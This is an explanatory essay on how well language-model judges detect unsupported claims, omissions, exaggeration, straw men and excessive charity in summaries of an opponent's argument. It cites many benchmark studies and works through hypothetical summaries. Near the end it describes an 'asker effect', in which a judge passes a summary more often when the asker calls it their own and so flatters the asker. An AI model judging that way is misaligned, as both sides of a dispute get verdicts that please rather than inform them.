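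When the researchers ranked the five summarising models by average score, DeliberationJudge's ranking had a correlation with the human one of 0.60 for representing opinions, 0.90 for neutrality and for suitability, and 1.00 for informativeness. Random errors largely cancel out in averages, so we would expect higher correlations here if noise had been lowering the item-by-item result. But there are only 120 ways to rank five models, and 21 of them would score 0.60 or better, so a random ranking would reach 0.60 more than one time in six.

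More ratings of the same item would help. If six people rated a summary against the same opinion, each with a reliability of 0.3, the reliability of their average would be 0.72, and the model's correlation in the example would rise from 0.42 to about 0.64. But averaging reduces only errors that differ from one annotator to the next. If most annotators forgive one false sentence among several true ones, as Zhang and colleagues found, averaging their ratings will not correct this, and a stricter model will still look wrong.

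## Can models find unsupported claims and missing points?

A summary can misreport its source by adding something or by leaving something out. To find additions, a model judge has to start from the summary and look back at the source. To find omissions, it has to start from the source. A full check therefore has four steps:

1. Split the summary into claims, each small enough to be true or false on its own.
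2. Look for a passage in the source that supports each claim, and mark any claim without one.
3. List the source's main points.
4. Look for each main point in the summary, and mark any that is missing.

Splitting matters because one sentence can mix true and false claims. S5, the critic's improved version of the AI expert's view, contains at least four: that the risk is one in ten, that the testing should be independent, that it costs little compared with the risk, and that a halt would push development into countries with laxer rules. The expert's statement supports only the first. A judge that reads the sentence as a whole may recognise the one-in-ten figure and accept the other claims too. People also do this. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators forgive a false sentence among several true ones, and that they had called some sentences faithful even though part of the sentence had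 no support.

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, turn the two checks into two fractions:

*coverage = key points included ÷ all key points in the source*

*faithfulness = key points included ÷ (key points included + false points added)*

Suppose a source has five key points, and a summary includes three of them and adds one false point. Its coverage is 3/5, or 0.60, and its faithfulness is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If the critic then deletes two of the three true points, coverage falls to 0.20 and faithfulness to 0.50, without the critic adding anything false. But if the summary had no false point, its faithfulness would stay at 1 until the critic deleted the last true point, so a summary can have perfect faithfulness and still omit all but one of the key points.

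Both fractions also depend on how finely the judge divides the text. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per news article, while Gemma-27b extracted 14. Both models are old, but any two judges can disagree about what counts as one claim, and their scores will then differ even if they agree about every fact.

### A test on political perspectives

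Ri and colleagues used these formulas to test judges on a task similar to judging a summary of an opponent's position. They took 50 documents from a collection that presents left-leaning and right-leaning opinion on the same topic side by side. Five graduate students highlighted the excerpts that best supported each document's stance, and a language model rewrote each excerpt as a key point. The researchers then made summaries by combining true and false points in varying numbers, which gave them 370 article-summary pairs with known coverage and faithfulness.

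Some of the false points came from the opposing side, and others reversed a real point. For example, one source article argued that Florida governor Ron DeSantis's plan for an election police force threatened democracy. A faulty summary described the article as praising the plan for strengthening democracy.

The main judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, which read the source and the summary and gave a whole-number score from 1 to 5. Its faithfulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the true values, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. But when the researchers compared summaries of the same source, the judge picked the more faithful one only 54 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of nine points, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

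Both results can hold because the correlation covers summaries of every source, while the second test compares only summaries that share a source. Suppose two summaries of one article have a true faithfulness of 1.00 and 0.80, and two summaries of another article have 0.33 and 0.25. A judge that gives the first two a 5 and the other two a 2 has a rank correlation of 0.89 with the truth. Its scores separate the good pair from the bad pair, but they don't show which summary is better within either pair. A critic choosing the fairer of two drafts needs the comparison within a pair, since both drafts describe the same opponent.

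A five-point scale makes ties common, and the researchers probably counted ties as failures. That would explain why a larger judge, Llama-3.3-70B, had a slightly higher correlation of 0.74 but picked the better summary only 34 per cent of the time. A judge whose scores track faithfulness that well is unlikely to prefer the worse summary in two cases out of three. The prompt may also have contributed to the ties. It asked for a faithfulness score but told the judge to take omitted arguments into account, so a complete summary with one false point could easily get the same score as a shorter one with none.

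The planted errors were not especially hard to find. AlignScore, a small program built to check whether one text supports another, picked the more faithful summary 77 per cent of the time. Mistral-7B-Instruct did much better on coverage than on faithfulness, with a correlation of 0.71 and the right choice in 74 per cent of pairs. None of the seven models tested as faithfulness judges chose correctly more than 59 per cent of the time, but all seven are now old, so this doesn't show how a current model would do.

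### What stronger models score

LLM-AggreFact, one of the main tests of current models, combines eleven collections of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a source. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a model accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing scores 50 per cent.

In November 2026, the best systems scored just under 80 per cent. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a system that their company sells, which combines the answers of three models. They report that it scored 79.5 per cent on all 29,320 test claims, level with the best result on the public leaderboard. One of the three, a general-purpose frontier model that they don't name, scored 79.6 per cent by itself on a sample of 2,992 claims. This model wrongly rejected about a fifth of the supported claims and missed about a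 fifth of the unsupported ones.

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, on 495 claims from the same benchmark. It scored 73.8 per cent, with a margin of about five points, and accepted 14 per cent of the unsupported claims. A higher reasoning setting raised the score only to 74.1 per cent. But even then the model typically used only about 21 tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning, so the test doesn't show what careful reasoning could achieve.

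Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 2,675 model-written texts, including summaries, from the RAGTruth collection. The judges included GPT-6 Sol, which is another OpenAI model, and Perplexity Decider, a much cheaper model that chooses between fixed labels instead of writing an answer.

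| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Flawed texts missed | Sound texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% |

Suppose these rates held for 1,000 summaries, of which 100 contained an unsupported claim. GPT-6 Sol would catch 94 of the 100 but would also flag about 259 of the 900 sound summaries, so nearly three in four of its flags would be wrong. Decider would raise only about 29 false alarms but would miss 31 or 32 of the flawed summaries. Both mistakes do harm in a heated dispute, because a false alarm amounts to accusing an honest critic of misrepresentation, and a miss lets a real misrepresentation stand.

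Models find it harder to check summaries of several sentences than single claims. On the part of LLM-AggreFact that pairs news articles with such summaries, the system that Hobbs and Hinson sell caught only 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, even though its overall score there was the best any system had achieved. One of its component models, which read each summary as a whole, caught 21. The full system was right about 15 summaries that this component got wrong, in eight of those cases because it read one sentence at a time. The errors that the component missed included wrong quantities and swapped sides, the second of which would ruin a summary of a dispute.

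These scores probably understate the judges' performance somewhat, because the human labels contain mistakes. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find unsupported content in news summaries from two older collections. The models agreed with the original labels 86 to 89 per cent of the time. Two of the researchers then re-examined 141 summaries on which the two models and the label had not all agreed. In 44 of these, both models had found an error in a summary labelled as sound, and the researchers confirmed 43. They had read the models' explanations first, which may have swayed them, but an explanation that points to specific words is also easy to check. The researchers agreed with the models less often when both had passed a summary labelled as flawed, siding with them in 27 of 40 cases.

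Current models also seem able to tell good content from good prose. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers and five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated summaries written by people and by the same five models. Both groups rated the human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness, although the crowd workers found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. This is encouraging, but the agreement is on averages over many summaries. A judge can get the broad pattern right and still fail to choose between two summaries of one text, as Mistral-7B-Instruct did.

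### What happens inside the judge

A judge's score can also poorly reflect what the model has computed about a summary. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of two open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, just before each gave a news summary a score from 1 to 5. They then trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict experts' ratings from a few dozen features of the activations.

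The probes usually agreed with the experts more than the scores did. Agreement is measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On whether a summary was consistent with its source, Qwen's score reached 0.53 and its probe reached 0.69, but Gemma's score did better than its probe, at 0.64 against 0.56. On whether a summary kept the important content, which is the measure closest to coverage, the probe improved Gemma's agreement only from 0.48 to 0.54.

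Part of the improvement may come from the probes' training rather than from hidden knowledge. The probes had learned from the experts' ratings of 1,280 other summaries, often of the same articles, so they could pick up how these experts used the scale, while the judges had only a written rubric. Still, the results suggest that asking for a single number discards information, and that an inaccurate score doesn't always mean the model failed to detect the fault. Someone using a commercial chatbot can't run a probe, because that requires access to the model's activations.

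Haldar and colleagues also found more features that respond to bad summaries than to good ones. In Gemma, 66 features were more active on summaries inconsistent with the source, and 21 were more active on consistent ones. Such features can respond to extra or altered words because those words are in the summary.

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, traced how this happens in Themis and Prometheus, two small models trained specifically as judges. They planted an error in a summary, then replaced some of the activations with those from the clean version to see which replacements restored the original rating. In the lower layers, the models detected the altered word and passed that information to the end of the prompt. The rating formed late, around layer 25 or 26 of 32. Swapped names and negations led to the lowest ratings, while changed numbers usually had less effect. By that standard,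 turning the expert's "not a halt" into a call for one would lower the rating of a critic's summary more than changing her one in ten to one in five. The researchers kept only the cases in which an error had changed the rating, so their results show how these judges process errors they detect, but not how often they miss one.

### Why missing points are harder

A summary can be unfair even if every sentence in it is true, because it can leave out important points. Summaries written by models also omit points more often than they add unsupported ones. In a study by Ri and colleagues, annotators found that one-sentence political summaries by Llama-3.1-8B left out an average of 3.1 key points and added an average of 0.8 unsupported ones. *ARC* (2025) found that every model it covered left out important arguments, especially when summarizing legal opinions.

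A judge can compare an unsupported claim with the source, but an omission leaves nothing in the summary to compare. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well model judges detect each kind of error in clinical notes, which AI programs now draft from recorded consultations. The researchers paired complete notes with flawed copies, removing a fact from 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202. They tried eight versions of a model judge, varying whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a score or a yes-or-no answer, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

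The eight versions rated the flawed note below its complete counterpart in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was a missing fact. Ties counted as half, and chance is 50 per cent. The researchers ran the judge, a GPT-family model, without any reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. A Gemini-family model that used some reasoning showed a similar gap, although it was better at spotting omissions in single notes.

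Asking about omissions didn't make the judge much better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. When the researchers added completeness to the simplest yes-or-no prompt, the judge flagged 40 per cent of the notes with a missing fact, up from 10 per cent, but it also flagged 32 per cent of the complete notes, up from 9 per cent.

The researchers had more success when they had a model list the facts in the consultation and then check whether the note contained each one. When the steps ran as separate calls, the model found 24.6 per cent of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of complete notes. With a single long prompt describing the same procedure, it found 36.9 per cent of the omissions, still missing more than three in five, and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of complete notes.

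Partial omissions were especially difficult. The best of the original eight versions ranked the pair correctly 69 per cent of the time when the fact was completely removed, 61 per cent when a fragment remained, and 53 per cent when the note still stated the fact somewhere else. The last case is hardly an omission, but the middle one is a realistic concern, since a critic might write that the expert "thinks a halt would be costly" without reporting that she rejects one.

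People miss omissions too, but perhaps not more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

#### Deciding which points matter

A list of points is useful only if it contains the right ones. When Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models' agreement was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric it rose to 0.66, although the researchers had also changed one of the models and had them grade more details. People also find this hard. In Ri and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators overlapped by 0.92 on a summary's key points but only 0.67 on a source's.

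Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a program to recognize which sentences of a medical record clinicians tend to keep in a summary, rather than asking a language model what matters. It learned from summaries that clinicians had written before language models were in wide use, and it reports any such sentences that a new summary leaves out. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 important omissions per summary among those it reported, compared with 3.3 for a method that used language models throughout. A critic has no comparable archive for one opponent, but the opponent's own abstract or conclusion may show which points she thinks matter.

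If someone names the point in advance, there is a way to test for it without asking the model a question. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change a fact in the source and measure how much less probable the summary becomes:

*effect = log-probability of the summary given the original source − log-probability given the changed source*

They divide each log-probability by the length of the summary. Suppose they changed the expert's "though not a halt" to "and even a halt". S1, which reports that she rejects a halt, should become less probable. The probability of S3, which doesn't mention a halt, should change much less.

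The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a particular fact and one without it, using four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. With one change to each source, the method ranked the summary that omitted the fact above the one that included it 71 to 78 per cent of the time. Averaging over several changes raised this to between 76 and 83 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the best method based only on reading the text. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also affected the summary's probability. When the researchers subtracted that effect, the single-change scores fell to between 59 and 62 per cent, which means that much of the signal came from wording.

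### Both checks on S3

S3 reads: "She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at perhaps one in ten and calls for mandatory testing before release." A judge that splits S3 into claims finds an estimate, a call for mandatory testing, and the condition that testing come before release. S3 keeps the expert's "perhaps", and her statement supports all three claims, so S3's faithfulness is 1.00.

S3 includes two of her four main points, so its coverage is 0.50. A judge that merged her rejection of a halt and her reasons for it into one point would list three points and give S3 0.67. A judge that added her remark about past technologies to the original four would list five points and give S3 0.40, and S1, the fair summary, would drop from 1.00 to 0.80. A coverage score is therefore hard to interpret without the list of points used to calculate it.

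The score also doesn't reflect that her rejection of a halt matters more than her reasons. A summary that omitted only the rejection and one that omitted only the reasons would both score 0.75. Grouping the points can make this worse. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a measure that sorts facts by their role in the argument, calculates coverage for each role, and averages the results. Suppose the roles here are her estimate, her two proposals (testing, but no halt) and her two reasons against a halt. A summary that left out only the rejection would then score (1 + ½ + 1)/3, or 0.83, and one that left out only the reasons would score (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67, so the more misleading summary would score higher.

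A direct question, such as "Does the summary report that she rejects a halt?", avoids this problem. For S3, the answer is plainly no. But a person or model must first read her statement and recognise that the question is worth asking.

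## Can models recognise exaggeration, straw men and excess charity?

A critic can misreport an opponent while covering exactly the same topics. S2, the exaggerated summary, covers both the risk of AI and what to do about it, but it turns the expert's guess into an expectation and her call for testing into a demand for proof of safety. S5 keeps her conclusions but gives better reasons for them than she did. To catch these faults, a model judge has to compare how strongly the summary and the original make each claim and how they argue for it.

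A direct test would give models a named author's argument and an opponent's restatement of it, ask whether the restatement is fair, and compare the answers with verdicts people had already agreed on. A brief search in late 2026 found no such test, though one may exist. The closest tests come from science, where researchers regularly report and criticise each other's work.

### The nearest tests

Researchers often misreport the papers they cite. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers surveyed how many focus groups other studies used, without recommending any number. They later examined 205 articles that referred to their survey and found that about half had presented its description as a recommendation.

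To test whether models notice such errors, Liu, Zhou and colleagues paired 1,453 citing sentences with the passages they cite. About a third of the sentences were correct, and each of the rest contained one of nine kinds of error. People had planted most of these errors. One kind was overgeneralisation, such as presenting a finding about Twitter as a finding about all social media. Eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had to label each sentence as correct or name its error.

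With reasoning switched on, the models separated correct sentences from incorrect ones with an F1 of 92 to 97 per cent. F1 is a score that falls with both misses and false alarms. The models were much worse at naming the subtler errors, scoring only 28 to 53 per cent for overgeneralisation.

The models may have noticed many of the overgeneralisations that they failed to label correctly. GPT-6.1-sol misjudged whether about 63 of the 1,453 sentences were correct. Even if all those mistakes fell among the 160 sentences that generalise too far, narrow a finding too much or have only partial support, it still flagged about 97 of the 160 as wrong in some way. It often noticed a fault without identifying it, so a critic would know that something needs fixing but not what. The high scores owe a lot to easy cases, since 431 of the 949 incorrect sentences had no support at all in the passage they cited.

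A model that looks for one kind of error may do better. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that write and check research papers. One agent compares a paper's claims with its evidence. To test it, the developers deliberately widened some claims, for instance by extending a result on one dataset to two. The agent flagged every widened claim in all three repetitions and raised two false alarms. Both false alarms concerned explanations that the paper argues for but does not measure, so a careful colleague might have objected too. But the developers were testing their own system on errors they had planted.

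Peer review is closer to a dispute, because reviewers criticise a paper and sometimes attack something that isn't in it. For *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students checked 657 criticisms and questions from reviews of 40 AI papers. They found that 15.2 per cent of the criticisms were incorrect or rested on a false premise about the paper, and that the paper had already answered 26.4 per cent of the questions.

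Eight models, the newest of them GPT-5, reached an F1 of only 0.38 to 0.48 at finding these misinformed points. The students found it hard too. Their median agreement across groups was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did better when they scored each premise of a criticism separately. On criticisms with supporting reasons, this raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.22 to 0.48. When the researchers also showed Claude Sonnet 4 the paper authors' reply, its F1 on those criticisms rose from 0.40 to 0.49.

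All three tests concern what a paper reports, which is usually less contested than what a person believes about AI regulation. They also leave out much of what makes a summary unfair, such as answering only the author's weakest argument, reading an ambiguous sentence in the least reasonable way, or giving the author a better argument than her own.

### Straw men without the original

Several benchmarks test whether models can recognise fallacies, including the straw man, but the models usually have to label just a single passage. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 older datasets into 46 tasks. In one task, a model reads a conclusion and chooses among 13 fallacies. In another, it marks the parts of a text that contain a fallacy and labels the type.

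ArgBench's main results are averages for broad skills, so they don't show how well a model labels straw men. DeepSeek-R1-32B, now an old model, had an F1 of 0.29 on the reasoning tasks, which include fallacy detection as well as tasks such as choosing the assumption that connects a reason to a claim.

Even a high score for detecting straw men would be weak evidence that a model can judge whether a summary is fair. A reader can recognise a personal attack from the passage alone, but to recognise a straw man they must also know what the other person said. S2 would be a fair summary of an author who expected a catastrophe and demanded proof of safety. A judge that sees only S2 must give the same verdict for that author as for the one S2 misrepresents, so it will be wrong about one of them.

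Such a judge can only go by how the passage sounds. If it treats extreme views as a sign of unfairness, it will flag fair summaries of positions that really are extreme.

LoFa, another benchmark, does give separate results for straw men, but it measures whether they persuade a model. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) first asked models factual questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly. They then stated a false answer without any argument and dropped the questions on which the model accepted it. On each remaining question, the model faced up to three arguments for the false answer, all using the same fallacy. Its resistance is the share of these questions on which it still hadn't accepted the false answer by the end.

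Llama-3.1-405B resisted straw men 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 77.2 per cent across ten fallacies. On one of the four question sets, GPT-4 resisted straw men 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 70.9 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3 resisted them 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90.4 per cent. All three models are old. The arguments also contained false facts that another model had made up, which might have misled the three models too. But the same material was available for all ten fallacies, and straw men still worked better than most of the others.

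A model can be persuaded by a straw man that it would label correctly if asked, or resist one only because it is sure of the answer. LoFa's results therefore suggest that a model judging a summary may be swayed by the critic's attack on it, which is a different problem from failing to recognise a straw man.

#### Do people agree on what is a straw man?

One of the few measurements of how far people agree comes from a study of writing style. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) investigated why phrases of the form "X rather than Y" had become so common in papers on natural language processing, the field that develops language models. They suspected that Y was often a straw man. For example, a researcher might write that something "is counted rather than assumed", though no author would admit to assuming it.

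Four coders read 151 of these sentences in context. They marked Y as a straw man if no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend it. The coders marked 42, 40, 12 and 7 sentences respectively. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.10 to 0.27 between pairs of coders.

The low figures have more than one cause. One pair of coders, who marked 42 and 7 sentences, had a kappa of 0.18 even though six of the seven were also among the 42. They mostly agreed about the clearest cases but set very different thresholds. Another pair, who marked 42 and 40 sentences, had similar thresholds but disagreed about which sentences were straw men. Their kappa of 0.16 implies that both marked only 16 of the same sentences, when about 11 would be expected by chance.

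Given only the definition, GPT-6 models had a kappa of 0.14 to 0.17 with the coder who marked 42 sentences. When they were also given examples that people had coded, they reached 0.27 with that coder and 0.22 with the one who marked seven. The human coders agreed with each other about as well, so these results don't show that the models were worse at the task than people.

The coders' judgments contained some signal. Two coders who had never judged whether the sentences were annoying saw a straw man, on average, in 34 per cent of the sentences that had annoyed another reader and in only 18 per cent of those that reader had found legitimate.

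These straw men were really hollow men, because the sentences did not attribute Y to anyone in particular. The coders had to guess what competent researchers believe and could not look it up. People would probably agree more often about S2 if they had the expert's statement, but nobody in this study tested that.

### How strongly does the author hold the view?

To recognise exaggeration, a judge must read the strength of a position correctly. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models and 112 debatable propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax". They gave a model a proposition and one of five stances, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and asked it to write an argument of up to 100 words. In a separate call, without seeing the first, the same model read the argument and chose the stance it expressed. They repeated this 100 times for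 each stance on each proposition.

The preservation rate is the average probability that the second call recovers the stance given to the first:

*preservation rate = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5*

Here p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of recovering each of the five stances. A model that always recovered the right stance would score 1, and a model that guessed at random would score 0.2. None of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the standard prompts.

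| Model | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Preservation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.996 | 0.147 | 0.703 | 0.136 | 0.982 | 0.593 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.962 | 0.599 | 0.800 | 0.168 | 0.903 | 0.686 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.857 | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.642 | 0.515 | 0.673 |

GPT-5.4 almost always recovered the strong stances, but it recovered the moderate ones, "Agree" and "Disagree", only about 14 per cent of the time. In about 82 per cent of the moderate cases, it reported a strong stance on the same side. It almost never reported a strong stance as a moderate one, which it would have done if it simply had trouble telling the two apart.

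A judge with this tendency might interpret the expert's "perhaps" as a firm conviction. It would then detect little exaggeration in S2 and might even classify S1, the fair summary, as an understatement of her view. A judge given both texts could do better, though, because it can compare "perhaps" with "expects" without first placing either on a five-point scale.

The preservation rate also depends on how the model writes. A model told to agree with a proposition may write such a one-sided case that anyone would call it strong. To separate the model's writing from its reading, Liu, Bien and colleagues asked nine people to label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each stance.

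GPT-5.4 made errors in both writing and reading. When it was told to agree, a majority of readers judged that each of its 20 arguments disagreed, so it had reversed the position in writing. When it was told to disagree moderately, the majority never called the resulting disagreement strong, but GPT-5.4 consistently did, which is a reading error. Individual readers matched the majority's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-5.4. Each reader's own label counted towards the majority, which slightly inflates the readers' figure. The results also come from a single proposition, which may not be typical. It contains a negative, and the researchers noticed that models sometimes mishandled negation.

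They also noticed that models sometimes mistook a cautious argument in favour, one that admits objections, for an argument against. The expert writes this way, calling her own estimate a guess before using it to support testing, so a model might misread how firmly she supports testing, or even whether she supports it.

The researchers tried several remedies. With GPT-4o-mini, neither worked examples nor shuffling the answer options nor asking the model to check its work raised the preservation rate by more than 0.02. GPT-5.4 improved more, in three steps:

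1. A reflection prompt told the writing call to compare its draft with the assigned stance, and the reading call to compare its answer with the argument, and to revise if they did not match. The rate rose from 0.593 to 0.613.
2. Phrasing the same instruction from the viewpoint of an impartial third party raised it to 0.637.
3. Adding a medium amount of reasoning raised it to 0.775.

In the final version, GPT-5.4 still reported a strong stance in about 30 per cent of the moderate cases. Its score for preserving neutrality also fell, from 0.72 to 0.61, when the researchers added reasoning. A critic who used this prompt to check for exaggeration would therefore get better answers about moderate views but worse ones about authors who take no side.

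### Arguments that come back better

Charity can conflict with faithfulness, and a model that has to rebuild someone's argument can easily be too charitable. Reconstructing an argument means listing its premises, including those the author left unstated, and showing how they lead to the conclusion. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, developed a system that does this automatically. It improves on the one that Ryu, Jang and colleagues had used for peer reviews, which worked as follows:

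1. A model rewrites the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion.
2. A model translates the list into formal logic, and a separate program checks whether the premises guarantee the conclusion.
3. A model translates the logic back into ordinary language, and a model judge decides whether the result is faithful to the original.
4. If the reconstruction fails either check, the first model tries again with feedback.

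The second step pushes the system towards excess charity. The older system required premises that guarantee the conclusion, but many good arguments are inductive, meaning they make their conclusion only probable, and bad ones may not support it at all. It turned 80.6 per cent of inductive arguments into deductive ones, which claim to be conclusive. It also failed to reconstruct 81.6 per cent of arguments with informal fallacies. Given the expert's remark that we have always tested powerful technologies, such a system might complete the logic by adding a premise she never stated, that we should continue whatever we have always done.

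The judge in the third step was supposed to catch such changes, but it answered only one broad question about faithfulness. Ryu, Chu and colleagues found that 44.2 per cent of the finished reconstructions misrepresented a premise, 20.0 per cent lacked an essential one, and 48.3 per cent included unnecessary ones. Some of the misrepresentations were overgeneralisations, such as changing "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" to "All medicines reduce cold symptoms". GPT-5.2 counted these errors, so the rates depend on another model's judgment.

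In the new system, the judge assesses three criteria separately. Accuracy means that the premises and conclusion match the original's meaning. Completeness means that every premise the argument needs is included. Parsimony means that there are no premises the conclusion doesn't need. The system also looks for fallacies before rebuilding an argument, so that it can leave them in place.

A human expert then reviewed 120 cases in which the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had chosen between two reconstructions of the same argument, and agreed with 107 of the choices (89.2 per cent). This is a good result for a task with so much room for interpretation, but the expert was checking decisions already made, which may have encouraged agreement. A choice between two reconstructions also doesn't show whether either is faithful enough. The researchers did not report how often the expert agreed with a judge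 that used the old, broad question, so the benefit of separating the criteria is uncertain.

The instruction most relevant to S5 is not to reward a reconstruction for "fixing" or "improving" the argument. A judge that follows it should prefer S1, because S5 credits the expert with a claim about countries with laxer rules that she never made.

But the judge cannot reject a premise just because the author left it unstated. About 41 per cent of the premises in the researchers' collection of reconstructions were implicit. When the expert says that a halt would lose us a great deal in medicine, she is clearly assuming that medical progress is worth having, and a good reconstruction may say so. The claim about laxer countries would also help her case, but her argument doesn't depend on it. The 89.2 per cent figure covers all kinds of differences between reconstructions, so it doesn't show how often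 the judge correctly distinguishes premises an argument depends on from claims that would only help it.

Models can also be too charitable to the critic. In the citation test, Liu, Zhou and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they tended to correct a wrong name or a garbled technical term before judging the sentence. A judge that did this with S2 might read "expects" as a careless way of saying "thinks possible" and pass a summary that would mislead other readers.

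### Do the reasons still support the right proposals?

A summary of a debate can get the balance of reasons wrong even when every sentence is accurate. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, propose a way to measure this. A model maps the debate as a network in which each argument supports or attacks a proposal or another argument. It maps the summary in the same way, and a calculation compares the two networks.

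Each proposal starts with a strength of 0.5, which rises with support and falls with opposition. In the researchers' examples, each argument has an initial strength of 0.2. Two independent arguments of strengths *a* and *b* combine to *a* + *b* − *ab*, so two arguments of 0.2 together have a strength of 0.36. For a proposal that has only supporters or only attackers,

*strength = 0.5 ± 0.5 × combined strength of the arguments*

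with a plus for support and a minus for attack.

The expert's statement is short enough to work through. Suppose the model finds two reasons for mandatory testing, the risk and the custom of testing technologies, and two reasons against a halt, the loss to medicine and the difficulty of enforcement. Testing then has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36, or 0.68, and a halt has 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.36, or 0.32. If the model counts the reasons in the summaries in the same way, it gets these results:

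| Text | Mandatory testing | A halt |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's statement | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| S1 (fair) | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| S3 (no mention of a halt) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| S4 (weak man) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| S5 (improved) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The researchers use five measures. One is whether each proposal's strength stays on the same side of 0.5, and a stricter one is whether that strength changes by more than a chosen amount, such as 0.1. The other three are the share of arguments connected to a proposal, the proportion of arguments for and against each proposal, and whether each proposal remains defensible against the objections to it.

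The measures depend on a model finding the links correctly, which is hard even for people. On 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human labels (support, attack or neither) 74 per cent of the time. The human coders, who were experts in European politics, agreed with each other on 76.6 per cent.

In the worked example, both measures of strength flag S3 and S4, because the strength of the proposal for a halt returns to 0.5 when a summary omits the reasons against it. Neither flags S5, although its reason against a halt is invented, because the measures compare only the strength of the proposals and the invented reason moves that strength in the right direction. Cunningham and colleagues leave matching individual arguments between a debate and its summary to future work.

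On testing alone, S4 gets the same score as S1 because the calculation gives the expert's weakest reason the same initial strength as her best one. The framework allows initial strengths to differ, for instance according to how many speakers used an argument. That could help with a long debate, but a single author usually gives each reason only once, so a judge would have to work out from her text which reasons her position depends on most.

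## Does the verdict depend on who is asking?

A person who asks a model whether a summary is fair usually has a side, and the prompt usually reveals it. The critic of mandatory testing would write "here is her statement, and here is my summary of it". The expert would paste the same two texts and write "here is my statement, and here is how a critic summarised it". A reliable judge would give both the same verdict.

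The asker effect can be written as the difference between two probabilities:

*asker effect = P(the summary passes when it is "mine") − P(the summary passes when it is "theirs")*

Suppose a researcher submits the same summary many times, sometimes labelled "mine" and sometimes "theirs". If the judge passes it 85 per cent of the time as "mine" and 40 per cent of the time as "theirs", the asker effect is 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45, or 45 percentage points. An effect of zero means the label makes no difference to the pass rate, and a negative effect means the judge passes the summary less often when it is labelled "mine".

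The number doesn't show which verdict is right. If the summary is S1, the fair one, the expert will wrongly hear 60 per cent of the time that the critic has misreported her. If it is S2, the exaggerated one, the critic will wrongly hear 85 per cent of the time that it is fair. Both errors please the person who asked. An average over many summaries can also hide the label's effect. If a judge passed half the summaries only when they were labelled "mine" and the other half only when they were labelled "theirs", the average effect would be zero, although every verdict would depend on the label.

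### Sixty disputes with the labels swapped

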